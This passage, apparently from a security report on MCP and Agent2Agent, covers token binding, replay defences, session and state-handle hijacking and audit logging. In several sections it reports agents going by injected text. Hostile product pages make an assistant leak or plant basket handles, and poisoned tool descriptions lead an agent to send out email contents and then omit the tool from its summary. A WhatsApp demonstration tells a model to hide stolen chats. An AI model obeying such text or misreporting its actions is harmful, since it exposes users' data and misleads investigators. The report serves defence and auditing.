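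In August 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) made finalising DPoP and driving its adoption a priority. The November roadmap assigns this to a working group that is still forming. The next version of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027, moved from December 2026, but the roadmap's plans are not firm commitments. An auditor should therefore not count the absence of DPoP as a breach of the current version.

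Operators can get part of the benefit sooner. Fett and colleagues allow an authorization server to tie only the refresh token to the client's key and to issue ordinary bearer access tokens. This requires changing the client and the authorization server but not the MCP servers. With short-lived access tokens, it would protect the refresh token, the more valuable credential, first.

During a gradual rollout, MCP servers without DPoP support will probably accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token, because they ignore the field with the key's hash. A server that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must reject a key-bound token that arrives with the `Bearer` label. Otherwise, a thief could use a stolen token without the key by changing its label to `Bearer`.

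Other designs compete with DPoP. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), an individual draft, proposes combining the token and the proof in a single envelope instead of sending them separately.

### Repeated messages

A repeated request may come from an attacker who copied it or from an honest client that never received the reply. Honest repeats are common enough that a server cannot treat every repeat as hostile. Version 2026-07-28 removed the feature that let a client resume a broken response stream, so a client whose connection fails must send the request again with a new request ID. The server may already have acted on the first request, for example by making a payment or sending an email, and it cannot tell from the ID that the two requests are the same.

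An operation is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Reading a file is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. The NSA points out that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency. A common solution is for the client to attach an idempotency key, a unique value for the intended action. Under the IETF draft standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), the server processes a request if its key is new. If the key arrives again after the operation has finished, the server returns the earlier result without repeating the operation.

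This method assumes that the client can recognise its own retry, which is harder when the client is an AI agent. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) explains that after a timeout the model reasons again and writes a new call. It may reword an argument, round a number differently or add a field. If the software computes the key from the request's content, the retry gets a different key and the server runs the action twice.

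The host should therefore create the key when the user approves the action, before the first attempt, and not let the model control it. The host still has to decide whether a reworded call is another attempt or a new action. If it can't tell, it could check with the server whether the first call succeeded, or ask the user.

Idempotency keys mainly protect against accidental repeats. An attacker with a bearer token can send the same payment with a new key. If the attacker repeats the request exactly, the server returns the saved result, which may be the confidential data the attacker wanted.

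### Signing and time-limiting messages

The NSA recommends adding cryptographic signatures to the JSON messages themselves, along with expiry times and data for detecting replays. Its guidance doesn't specify a message format, but a typical design would work as follows.

1. The client adds an expiry time, the server's address and a random one-time value to the message.
2. It signs the whole message with its private key.
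3. The server verifies the signature, checks the address and the expiry time, and looks up the one-time value in a list of those it has seen.
4. If the value is new, the server stores it until the message expires and runs the call.

The signature covers the tool's name and inputs, which a DPoP proof leaves out. A compromised gateway could still read a message, but it could not change a payment amount or deliver the message twice.

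The list of one-time values needs little memory. At 100 requests a second and a five-minute expiry, the server has to remember 30,000 values, which take just under a megabyte as 32-byte hashes. Sharing the list is harder. Version 2026-07-28 removed protocol sessions so that operators can run many copies of a server without shared state, but to catch a repeat that reaches a different copy, every copy has to check the same list before acting. The same applies to DPoP's `jti` values, and Fett and colleagues acknowledge that strict checking is not always feasible.

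The sender and receiver of a signed message must turn it into exactly the same bytes before signing or verifying it. JSON allows the same data to be written with different spacing or field order, so they need to agree on one fixed form. A gateway that legitimately edits a message will break the signature. Since MCP defines no signed format, an organisation that adds one can use it only with clients and servers it controls or has agreements with. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, judging by the short delays in the AttestMCP tests.

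For most MCP servers, short-lived tokens with a working audience check should come first. Signed messages make more sense for payments, deletions and similar actions, particularly where requests pass through another organisation's gateway. Signing doesn't help when hostile text has steered the model, because the genuine client will sign whatever call the model writes.

### Replay defence in the HDP proposal

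The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (*HDP*; Dalugoda, 2026) takes a different approach to replay and aims to preserve evidence of what a person authorised when one agent passes work to another. An HDP token records the person, the permitted task and a session identifier. Each participating agent adds a signed entry to a chain in the token. The HDP token accompanies a task and does not replace the access token.

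A program that receives an HDP token checks the version, the expiry time and the issuer's signature. It then checks that the chain has no gaps, that every entry's signature is valid and that the chain is within its maximum length. Finally, it compares the session identifier with that of the current session. The program can do all this offline with the issuer's public key.

Two of these checks limit replay. The token expires, by default after 24 hours, and it works only in the session the issuer created it for. Dalugoda concludes that a stolen token is useful only within that session, and recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more.

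| | DPoP | Signed message | HDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | Method, address, time and access token | The whole message | The person's authorisation and the chain of agents |
| How long a captured copy works | Usually seconds or minutes | Until the message's expiry time | Up to 24 hours by default, in the same session |
| Whether the server detects an exact repeat | Yes, if it remembers proof identifiers | Yes, if it remembers one-time values | No |

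HDP does not check for repeated tokens because agents are supposed to present the same token many times during a task. An attacker inside the session can therefore attach a copied token to another request. The token's scope may list the permitted tools, but HDP relies on the application to check the agent's actions against it.

The session check also depends on where the receiving program gets the session identifier. Dalugoda assumes that the issuer and the agents' software agree on it beforehand over a secure channel. HDP tokens are not encrypted, so anyone who steals one can read the identifier and, if the program accepts identifiers from the caller, supply the right one. MCP version 2026-07-28 has no protocol sessions, so an application that adopts HDP has to create and protect its own.

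A more basic weakness of HDP version 0.1 is that all signatures, including those on the agents' entries, use the issuer's key. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2 and excludes theft of the issuer's key from the threats that HDP addresses. But if the agents hold that key to sign their entries, an attacker who compromises one of them can sign a new token with any person, task and expiry time instead of replaying an existing one.

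## Stolen session identifiers and state handles

A server often has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. It stores the data and gives the client an identifier to send back when it needs the data. Anyone who has seen or guessed the identifier can send it, so it doesn't prove who the caller is. The server therefore has to check that the data belong to the user identified by the access token. Many MCP servers have left out this check, both with the session IDs of older versions of the protocol and with the state handles that replaced them.

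### How session IDs worked

Through version 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol, a remote server could issue a session ID when it answered the client's opening handshake. *Transports* (2025) required the client to return the ID in the `MCP-Session-Id` header with every later request. Software handled this exchange, and the model never saw the ID.

The session also determined where the server sent its messages. A client could hold open a stream, a long-lived HTTP response that carried results and notices, and could reconnect to collect messages it had missed. A thief with the session ID could therefore carry out two kinds of attack, which Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes separately.

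The simpler attack is impersonation. The thief calls tools with the stolen ID, and a server that checks nothing else treats the calls as the victim's. The other attack places events in the victim's queue, and works when an operator runs several copies of a server:

1. The victim's client connects to copy A and receives a session ID.
2. The attacker sends a request with the same ID to copy B.
3. Copy B puts the resulting event in a queue that all copies share, labelled with the session ID.
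4. Copy A collects everything under that label and sends it to the victim's client.
5. The client acts on the attacker's content as if it had asked for it.

The attacker doesn't need to see any reply. A false result can steer the model, and a notice that the tool list has changed can leave the client with tools the user never knew about.

Version 2025-11-25 required servers that implement authorization to verify every request, forbade them to use sessions for authentication, and required unpredictable session IDs. It recommended, but did not require, binding each session to a user, for example by storing data under `<user_id>:<session_id>`, with the user ID taken from the verified token. Of these measures, only the binding stops a thief who has their own valid account.

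### Session flaws in published software

The MCP component of Oat++, a C++ web framework, broke the rule that session IDs must be unpredictable. It used the session's memory address as the ID, and programs reuse memory addresses. *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, explains that an attacker could open and close many sessions, record the IDs, and wait for the server to give one of them to someone else. In JFrog's trial on a test server, a user asked Claude to find an image-processing package, and the attacker sent requests under old IDs. Claude showed the attacker's package and dropped the real answer. Many clients accept only replies with the event number they expect, but when the numbers count upwards, an attacker can try the low ones until one works.

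The official Ruby SDK stored one stream for each session ID and did not check who was connecting. According to GitHub's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026), a second connection with the same ID replaced the first, so an attacker who used a victim's session ID received the victim's tool results and the victim received nothing. Version 0.9.2 fixed the flaw. When the advisory appeared in March 2026, only two of the ten official SDKs, C# and Go, bound sessions to users.

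The Ruby advisory praised the Python SDK for refusing a second stream, but that protected only the stream. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) disclosed in July that the SDK looked up sessions by ID alone, so anyone with another user's session ID and a valid token of their own could send messages into that user's session. The attacker also received the reply over Streamable HTTP, but over the older HTTP+SSE transport it went to the victim's stream. The IDs were random, so the attacker had to find one in a log or in network traffic. The flaw was rated 7.1 out of 10.

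Since version 1.27.2, the SDK has recorded the client ID that created each session, along with the token's issuer and subject if the developer's code supplies them. If a later request doesn't match these details, the SDK responds as if the session did not exist. People who use the same hosted assistant share its client ID, so if the developer leaves out the subject, they can still enter one another's sessions.

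### Why version 2026-07-28 removed sessions

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that the project adopted, argued for the change less on security grounds than because nobody could say how long a session lasted. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications opened one at launch, and web clients typically opened one per page. A server that kept a shopping basket in the session might lose it before the next call, or share it among unrelated conversations.

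A session also held only one of each kind of state, such as a shopping basket or a browser. If an agent sends out several helpers to research purchases, they should fill the same basket but browse different sites, and neither a shared session nor separate sessions allow both. Because a server could vary its tool list by session, clients had to fetch the list again for each new session.

For the proposal, a language model classified a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers by how they used the session ID. 90% made no reference to it in their own code, 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied login data to it.

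Under version 2026-07-28, a server that needs to keep state between calls creates a state handle. In Alexander's example, the model calls `create_basket`, receives a `basket_id`, and passes that ID as an ordinary argument when it calls `add_item` or `checkout`. The protocol does not define a handle type, so the SDK treats a handle as ordinary text and cannot check who owns it. Each tool that accepts a handle must therefore check ownership itself.

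Live systems still use sessions. The new version removed them without a transition period, but developers can keep a server that depends on sessions on an older version until they rewrite it. An SDK that supports several versions keeps its session code, so an auditor may have to test a single server for both stolen session identifiers and stolen state handles.

### How an attacker hijacks a handle

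Model Context Protocol sets out the attack in four steps:

1. A signed-in user's client calls a tool, and the server's reply contains a new handle.
2. An attacker learns this handle or guesses it.
3. The attacker sends a tool call of their own and puts the handle among its inputs.
4. The server never compares the caller with the handle's owner, so it reads or changes the first user's data.

Step 2 is easier with handles than with session IDs. Alexander acknowledges that handles will end up in chat logs, in copied and pasted text, and in the instructions that one agent gives another. Model Context Protocol specifies that a server can also ask clients to copy an argument, such as a handle, into an HTTP header by marking it `x-mcp-header` in the tool's definition. This helps a gateway route calls that concern the same basket, but it also puts the handle in any log that records headers.

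The model can also leak the handle. Suppose an assistant is filling a basket and reads a supplier's product page that contains hidden instructions to include the basket ID in its next search, which goes to a server the attacker runs. The attacker gets the handle without accessing the shop's server. Backslash Security, a security vendor, points out that this trick didn't work on session IDs, because they weren't in the conversation.

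Hostile text can also plant a handle. The attacker creates a basket under their own account and hides its ID in the product page, with an instruction to use it. The model then puts the user's order and delivery address into the attacker's basket, and the attacker reads them with a legitimate request. The only suspicious call comes from the honest user, so the server has to check ownership on writes as well as reads.

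Version 2026-07-28 forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication, so a server that complies will refuse a handle that an attacker has read or planted in this way if it comes from the wrong user. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) describes such a handle as a valid credential, but that is true only of a server that breaks this rule.

### Storing state under the user and the handle

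The recommended fix is the one that version 2025-11-25 recommended for sessions. The server stores the data under `<user_id>:<handle>`, takes the user ID from the verified token, and rejects the handle if any other user presents it. Here is a call to an office-supplies server:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: supplies.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Content-Type: application/json
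Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: checkout

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "checkout",
    "arguments": { "basket_id": "bsk_Vq7mT2xKc9LrW4nPz8YdHs" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
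    }
  }
}
```

The user who created the basket sends this request, and then a colleague who found the handle in a shared chat sends the same request with a different token.

| | Owner's request | Colleague's request |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Valid, with `sub` equal to `user-4821` | Valid, with `sub` equal to `user-7350` |
| Handle | `bsk_Vq7mT2xKc9LrW4nPz8YdHs` | The same |
| Key the server looks up | `user-4821:bsk_Vq7m...` | `user-7350:bsk_Vq7m...` |
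| Result | The server finds the basket and places the order | The server finds nothing and returns an error |

The colleague's token was issued for this server, so it passes every check from the previous section, including audience and scope, and only the lookup fails. If the server accepts tokens from more than one issuer, the key should include the issuer too.

Alexander recommends telling the model plainly that a basket has expired, so that it can create a new one. The server should give that message only to the basket's owner. Anyone else should get the same error as for a handle that never existed, so that they can't tell from it whether they guessed a real handle.

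A server without logins has no user to compare, so possession is the only thing it can check. Alexander advises such servers to generate handles with at least 128 random bits and to limit their lifetime. Short handles are much weaker than they look. Six hexadecimal characters allow about 16.8 million combinations, and if 10,000 baskets are open, an attacker needs about 1,700 guesses on average to hit one. At 100 guesses a second, that takes 17 seconds. With 128 bits, guessing is hopeless. (Alexander suggests the common UUIDv4 format, which has 122 random bits, but the difference has no practical effect.)

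Binding handles to users doesn't protect employees from one another if a gateway signs in to the server under one account for the whole company, because every handle then belongs to the same user. It also can't stop a thief with a stolen access token, or hostile text that makes the model misuse the user's own basket.

It also conflicts with one of Alexander's arguments for handles, that a user can pass one to a colleague or to another agent. If the other agent signs in as a different user, a server that follows the recommendation will refuse it. To allow sharing, the server needs a list of the people the owner has shared the basket with, much as an online document does.

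### Whether handles are safer than sessions

The protocol's maintainers think the change made servers more useful because a model can reason about a handle it can see, combine handles from different tools and pass them from one step to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Hidden session data allowed none of this. The change also helps auditors, because a call now identifies the data it touches. Previously, a session ID covered everything a client did, and some clients changed the ID at every call.

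Alexander says the greater visibility of handles increases their exposure but isn't a new kind of vulnerability, and cites the Python SDK's flaw as evidence that session IDs already acted as credentials. Akamai, which sells network security, says the new version eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that it leaves developers responsible for building security boundaries. Kale likewise argues that a server must now check every call instead of relying on a check at the start of a session. Well-built servers already did this because version 2025-11-25 required them to verify every request.

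The more serious objection is that each server's developer must now do the checking. Descope, which sells login software, observes that the session ID belonged to the transport, where developers were already looking for security problems, whereas the server's own developer invents the handle. When the Python SDK failed to bind sessions, one release fixed it for every server that upgraded. With handles, a developer who checks ownership in `add_item` but forgets `checkout` has a vulnerability that no SDK update will repair. Alexander's own migration advice makes this mistake easy by describing the change as mechanical and telling developers to replace the table of sessions with a table of handles. A developer who did only that would store baskets under the handle alone, although the proposal elsewhere calls for an ownership check on every call.

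However, central checking had a poor record: eight of ten official SDKs still did not bind sessions in March 2026. Large services such as GitHub already accept visible identifiers, such as pull request numbers, and decide access from the user's account. For these services, handles are probably no worse than sessions. The danger is greater for small servers that are storing shopping baskets or browser windows under a handle for the first time.

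### Contexts without owners in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one AI agent delegate tasks to another, often at a different company. Google introduced it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance that June. An A2A agent can use an identifier called `contextId` to remember a conversation across several tasks, much like a state handle.

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, searched version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification for weaknesses that remain even when everybody follows the rules. They assumed that all parties obey every requirement and recommendation and switch on every optional safeguard. Their method has three stages:

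1. Language models turned the specification's text into 929 structured statements and checked each one against the source.
2. The 283 statements that describe a change of state became a finite-state machine, a map of the situations an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to another. After removing duplicates, it had 37 states and 76 transitions.
3. A model looked for harmful paths through the map, and another pass tried to refute each one by finding a rule that forbids it. The first three authors then reviewed the survivors by hand.

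Five runs produced 17 different candidates. The automatic check rejected one. The reviewers discarded one duplicate and four false alarms, which left 11 vulnerabilities.

| Stage of an exchange | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Agents can claim skills they lack; gaps in the rules for trusting signing keys |
| Starting a task | A client can enter another client's context |
| Running a task | Streams can leak data after access is revoked; no integrity protection for results sent in pieces; conflicts between simultaneous requests; unverified addresses for notifications |
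| Pausing for input | Permissions can widen; the user's identity disappears along a chain of agents; agents can wait on each other for ever; no time limit on a pause |

A2A binds each task to the client that created it, but has no field that records a context's creator. An attacker with a valid login can send a message that contains the victim's `contextId` and no task ID. A2A allows the agent to start a new task in that context, so the agent answers with access to the victim's earlier conversation, which may include approvals and business data. The attacker's messages also stay in the history and influence the victim's later tasks.

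Lotfi and colleagues propose that agents bind each context to its creator and let the owner authorise sharing. They modelled this rule in Alloy, a tool that searches a design for counterexamples. Alloy found the attack under the existing protections but not after they added the ownership rule. The result shows a gap in A2A's rules, but some A2A agents may still be safe, since a careful developer can check ownership without being told to. The same analysis would probably not find this attack in MCP, because MCP's guidance recommends binding handles to users and the study assumes that everyone follows recommendations.

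An attacker can steal credentials when a chain of agents loses track of who made a request. Suppose a user's agent passes a task to an attacker's agent, which passes it to a third agent that needs a login. The request for credentials travels back to the user without identifying who made it, so it seems to come from the user's own agent. The attacker's agent can keep the credentials that pass through it and reuse them. The proposed remedy is a signed record of the whole chain, with each token tied to one audience and one key.

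The reported precision of 73.3% means that 11 of the 15 distinct candidates that passed the automatic check were real vulnerabilities. The F1 score of 84.6% combines precision with recall, the share of real vulnerabilities found. It implies a recall of 100%, but the total includes only the vulnerabilities that the method itself found, so the score doesn't measure how many it missed. On 14 other protocols with known answers, the mapping stages recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, and the method would miss an attack that depends on a missing transition.

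Lotfi and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find attacks from the specification alone. It produced nine candidates in two runs, and none passed the same checks. The map clearly helped, but people still did much of the filtering, since the automatic check caught only one of the full method's five invalid candidates. The researchers reported the context and identity weaknesses to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

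## What a log must record to serve as evidence

The Model Context Protocol doesn't require anyone to keep an audit log, a record for reconstructing who did what. In its May 2026 guidance on version 2025-11-25, the NSA found that the specification offers basic advice on logging and leaves the rest to developers. As a result, many implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational data, though the guidance gives no count. Version 2026-07-28 adds a standard way to link records from different programs but doesn't require anyone to keep them.

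To serve as evidence, a log must tie each action to an identity that some program verified, and any later changes to the log must be detectable. A debugging log may record only the tool's name, how long the call took and whether it failed, which is little help when a user denies deleting a file.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension to the protocol in which every operation would carry details of identity, delegation and risk, and an audit log would cover each important action from start to finish. The paper illustrates the design with worked examples. Until clients and servers adopt something like it, each operator has to decide what to record.

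### Five places to keep a log

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's request, the tool descriptions the model received, the call it wrote, the user's approval and the result | What the server did with the call, and any use of a stolen token from another machine |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, with the time, source address and headers | Local stdio servers, connections that bypass it, and the user's request |
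| MCP server | The contents of the verified token, the tool's inputs and result, and the server's own calls to other services | Why the model made the call, and whether the program with the token is the one that obtained it |
| Authorization server | Logins, consent, client registrations, new tokens and the use of refresh tokens | Tool calls, unless MCP servers ask it to validate each token |
| Downstream service | The final effect, such as a deleted file or a sent email | The user, if the MCP server calls under its own account |

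*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that the host, the client and the server each log which tools the model chose, with which inputs and in response to which prompt. It also suggests centralising logging in a gateway so that each component doesn't need its own. But a gateway can't replace the host's log, because the user's prompt normally doesn't reach the gateway.

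The party that keeps a log can also falsify it. The fake Postmark server could have accurately logged every tool call and still left out the blind copy, which appeared only in the email records. Records from two places are much stronger evidence than records from one, especially if an attacker would have to break into two systems to make them agree.

### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Question |
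|---|---|
| Time | When did the call happen? |
| Verified user (`sub`) | On whose authority did the caller act? |
| Issuer (`iss`) | Which authorization server vouches for that user? |
| Client ID | Which registered client obtained the token? |
| Audience (`aud`) | For which server did the issuer create the token? |
| Token ID (`jti`) or a hash of the token | Which other calls used the same token? |
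| Source address | Where did the request come from? |
| Tool name | What did the caller want to do? |
| Hash of the tool definition | Which description and input format did the model have? |
| Arguments | Which document, recipient or amount did the call name? |
| Result hash | Is this copy of the document the one the server returned? |
| Trace ID | Which records elsewhere belong to the same task? |

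The NSA asks for the exact parameters, the identities involved, source information from the HTTP headers and, where feasible, hashes of the results. The other fields help investigators identify the attacks. Without the token's audience, for example, an investigator can't tell whether a server accepted a token meant for another server.

The file store's record of the call for the board deck might look like this:

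```json
{
  "seq": 20418,
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:31:07.214Z",
  "trace_id": "7c1e0b52d94f4a6e8b3d5f2097ac61e4",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "client_id": "https://desk-assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "jti": "5f0c9a7e-31d2",
  "source_ip": "203.0.113.24",
  "tool": "fetch_document",
  "tool_definition_sha256": "9b41...e07c",
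  "arguments": { "title": "Q3 board deck" },
  "outcome": "completed",
  "result_sha256": "c2f8...51aa"
}
```

This record is good evidence that somebody presented a valid token for `user-4821` and received the deck, but not that the user asked for it. A thief with the same bearer token would leave the same record, perhaps with a different source address. The host's record of the request and the approval could show whether the user asked for it.

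The server should log the user, issuer, audience, client ID and token ID from the token after verifying it. The client can put any name in `clientInfo`, so if the log includes that name, it should go in a separate field marked as the sender's claim. The same goes for the contents of a token whose signature fails verification, since a forger can write any user into it.

A log must also record refused calls. The NSA wants logs to help detect repeated or malformed requests and authorization failures, and a log of successful calls contains none of these.

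The server should also write a record both before and after it runs a tool. If it crashes during a call, the log will contain a start record without a finish record, so an investigator knows to check whether the action took place. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) uses this method in a design for financial companies.

The host or gateway should compute the hash of the tool definition from the text it received, since a malicious server can log a false definition. The host also has to keep one copy of the full text for each hash. With only the hash, an investigator could prove that a description had changed but could not read the new instructions.

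### Following one task across several programs

A trace links the records of one task as it passes through several components. Version 2026-07-28 of Model Context Protocol reserves three names for this purpose in a message's `_meta` field: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Their values must follow World Wide Web Consortium formats. The convention of carrying them in `_meta` comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces, logs and measurements. Some software development kits already used these names. According to Model Context Protocol, the specification had to settle them because another kit might have added a prefix, which would have kept the two kits' records from matching.

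For the board deck, the client might send:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e0b52d94f4a6e8b3d5f2097ac61e4-b2a90c4e17d3f685-01"
}
```

The value has four parts. `00` is the format version. The long string is the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole task. The shorter string identifies the step that sent this message, and `01` means the sender recorded the step.

1. The host creates the trace ID when the user asks for the deck, and logs the request and the model's call under it.
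2. The client sends `traceparent` with the call.
3. The file store logs the trace ID and creates a new identifier for its own step.
4. If the file store calls a storage service, it passes on the trace ID with its own step identifier.
5. A collecting system gathers every record with that trace ID and arranges the steps as a tree.

Model Context Protocol describes this result as a single tree that runs from the host application to whatever the server calls downstream. But trace context is optional and a client can put any value in it, so an attacker can leave it out or copy the trace ID of a legitimate task. The ID therefore helps an investigator find records but doesn't prove that they belong together.

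Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save storage. Sampling is fine for finding slow requests but not for evidence, because a discarded trace may be the one an investigator needs. The audit log should therefore record every call itself and include the trace ID as a field.

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers let a gateway log the tool's name without reading the body. The gateway must still read the body to get the trace ID, which is in `traceparent`, but Model Context Protocol mentions a further proposal to forward `_meta` values to HTTP headers.

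A dishonest client could write `fetch_document` in the header and `delete_document` in the body. Servers that read the body must reject such a request, and version 2026-07-28 gives this error its own code, -32020. The gateway should log the server's response next to the tool's name. Otherwise its log would show a harmless-looking call with no sign that the server refused it. If the server skips the check, the gateway's log will name the wrong tool, and the entry can be corrected only from the server's own record or the downstream service.

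### The end of protocol logging

Older versions of MCP have a logging feature that lets the server send messages about its work to the client. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) deprecates it as of version 2026-07-28. Existing local servers should write to `stderr`, a program's separate output for errors and diagnostics, and others should move to OpenTelemetry. The maintainers may remove the feature in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. According to the official Python SDK's documentation, nothing within the protocol replaces it.

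Auditors lose little, because the feature was never suited to providing evidence. The server decided what to put in the messages and sent them to the client, which may be the program under suspicion. In version 2026-07-28, the server may send them only if the request asks for them. An auditor who finds a server that still uses the feature should ask whether anyone stores the messages and whether the operator keeps a separate log.

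### When the log names the wrong party

A downstream service can record only the identity it receives. In the earlier example of a contract archive that stores its documents with an outside service, that identity depends on which token the archive sends.

| What the archive sends | What the storage service logs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The client's own token (passthrough) | `user-4821`, through the desktop assistant | The archive, which actually made the request |
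| A token for a shared service account | `archive-service` | The user |
| A token from token exchange | `user-4821`, with the archive acting for them | Nothing, if the authorization server includes both |

With token passthrough, an investigator may search the user's laptop for a program that was running on the archive's server. With a shared account, every employee's requests look the same in the storage service's log, so an investigator can't tell which user copied a thousand contracts and which colleagues read one each. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends token exchange because it preserves accountability.

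Some older services accept only a service account. In that case, the archive can log the storage service's request number next to the verified user, so that an investigator can match the two logs. This is weaker evidence, because the investigator must trust the archive's record of which user each request was for.

Shared accounts also make it harder to show what an agent could have done. Guda and colleagues describe a credit company whose identity system couldn't limit a credential to one agent's task, so its agents received service accounts with far more permissions than they needed. Reviewers found permissions that nobody could justify, although no agent had misused them. The company also had to log the messages that passed between agents, because when one agent retrieves documents and another makes the recommendation, a log of each model's output doesn't identify which agent's contribution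 decided the outcome.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Many developers check an agent's work by reading its summary of what it did. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) compared such summaries with traces of the actual tool calls. The test agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and had access to an inbox of five emails and a tool for sending messages. The attacks came from poisoned tool descriptions or a malicious server.

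In 12 of the 19 runs, the agent sent a message out, and all 12 of its summaries left out the name of the tool, which the trace recorded. One summary described sending the full content of the emails to `bob.sheffield@contoso.com`, but the agent had used `send_teams_message`, which posts to Microsoft Teams. An investigator who had only the summary would probably search the mail server and find nothing.

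No summary denied an action, invented one or understated how much data the agent sent. The reported 63.2% divergence is the share of runs in which the agent sent something. This is weak evidence that agents mislead people, because a summary for an ordinary user has little reason to name a tool, and the result comes from one model in one scenario. It does show that a truthful summary can still lead investigators to the wrong system.

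The traces also showed that in one run, the attack failed because the message didn't reach the attacker, but the agent had posted the full text of several emails, which a pass-or-fail result would have hidden.

A stronger reason not to rely on the agent's account is that the model writes its summary from the same context that contains the attacker's instructions. In the WhatsApp demonstration, those instructions told the model not to mention the stolen chats. Ordinary software can log a tool call regardless of what the model writes about it. The summary is still worth keeping as evidence of what the user read.

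Adding logs can take little code. Hao and Tan removed the weaknesses that their code scanner found in three small servers by adding structured logs, lists of permitted recipients and input checks, which took an average of 27 lines of code per server. Missing logs accounted for 13 of the 29 weaknesses, the largest category. Hao and Tan built the servers to be vulnerable, so this share isn't an estimate of how often real servers lack logs.

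### Logs that nobody could connect to a customer

The credit company in Guda and colleagues' study used agents to verify applicants' identities, a check that financial companies call "know your customer". Previously, automated rules and manual review handled about 100 cases a day, and each case typically took two to three days. The agents resolved roughly four in five cases on the same day.

US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered, so an auditor starts from a case number and works back to the evidence. The logs recorded the agents' tool calls but not the case numbers. An auditor could see that an agent had retrieved a document or checked a policy, but couldn't reliably tell for which applicant. The records were adequate for debugging, and the gap came to light through internal audit rather than an attack.

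The company then required every tool call to carry the case number in a header, and logged each response under the same number. Auditors could then reconstruct all the calls for a case from its number alone. The repair took a lot of work because the existing tools had no place for a case number, so developers had to change, retest and revalidate each one. Guda and colleagues conclude that companies should decide on such identifiers before building their tools.

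The agents' logs also record the version of each policy document an agent used. Auditors had found an agent still asking applicants with high credit scores for an extra identity check. The compliance team had dropped the check, but the agent was using the old document because a reviewer had not yet approved the new one. Without the version in the log, it would be hard to work out which applicants the old rule had affected.

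The log needs both a trace ID and a case number. A trace ID alone would not have solved the problem, because one case can last several days and include a human review, and an agent may start a new trace each time it resumes work. In version 2026-07-28, the `baggage` field could carry the case number without changing the tools' inputs, though each server would still have to log it and pass it on.

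This is one company's experience, told by people who worked on the system. The company's audit records are confidential, and the code Guda and colleagues published runs on synthetic data. Their account of the gap is still fairly credible because it describes a failure in their own work.

### Secrets and private data in the log

A log of complete request headers contains working access tokens, so servers and gateways should remove the `Authorization` header before writing each entry and record the token's `jti` or a hash of the token instead. A SHA-256 hash is safe for a long random token because nobody can guess the token or recover it from the hash.

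Hashing gives less protection to data with few possible values. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values. A modern graphics card can hash all of them in seconds, so an attacker who steals the log can find the number by comparing hashes. A keyed hash prevents this if the operator stores the key separately from the log.

Tool arguments, including state handles, can also enter logs by accident when a server asks clients to copy them into HTTP headers. Many web servers and proxies log headers, so a developer who marks a patient number or an account name for copying may spread it to systems that nobody thought to protect. Trace context can contain identifiers that connect a person's activities, so the Model Context Protocol tells developers to follow their usual rules for handling data.

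The NSA's advice to log exact parameters conflicts with the goal of storing as little personal data as possible. A log that holds only hashes protects privacy better, but an investigator can't search it for a stolen document's title or a hidden instruction. A reasonable compromise is to keep the arguments and results in a separate encrypted store and put only their hashes in the log. The operator can then delete a customer's data when the law requires it without altering the log.

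The law may also set a minimum retention period. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. According to Guda and colleagues, high-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, and these obligations apply from 2 December 2027.

Logs can carry attacks as well. If a server logs a tool result that contains hidden instructions, those instructions may steer an AI model that later analyses the log. An attacker may also put line breaks in an argument to create what looks like a separate record. Structured formats such as JSON prevent these false records if the software encodes the text properly.

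### Detecting changes to the log

An attacker who breaks into a server may also edit its log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each record includes the hash of the previous record, and the software computes its own hash from the two together:

own hash = H(previous hash + content of this record)

Here H is a function such as SHA-256. A chain of three records might look like this, with short invented values in place of real hashes:

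| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:31, `user-4821`, `fetch_document` | `0000` | `a91f` |
| 2 | 09:40, `user-4821`, `delete_document` | `a91f` | `3c07` |
| 3 | 09:52, `user-7350`, `fetch_document` | `3c07` | `e5b2` |

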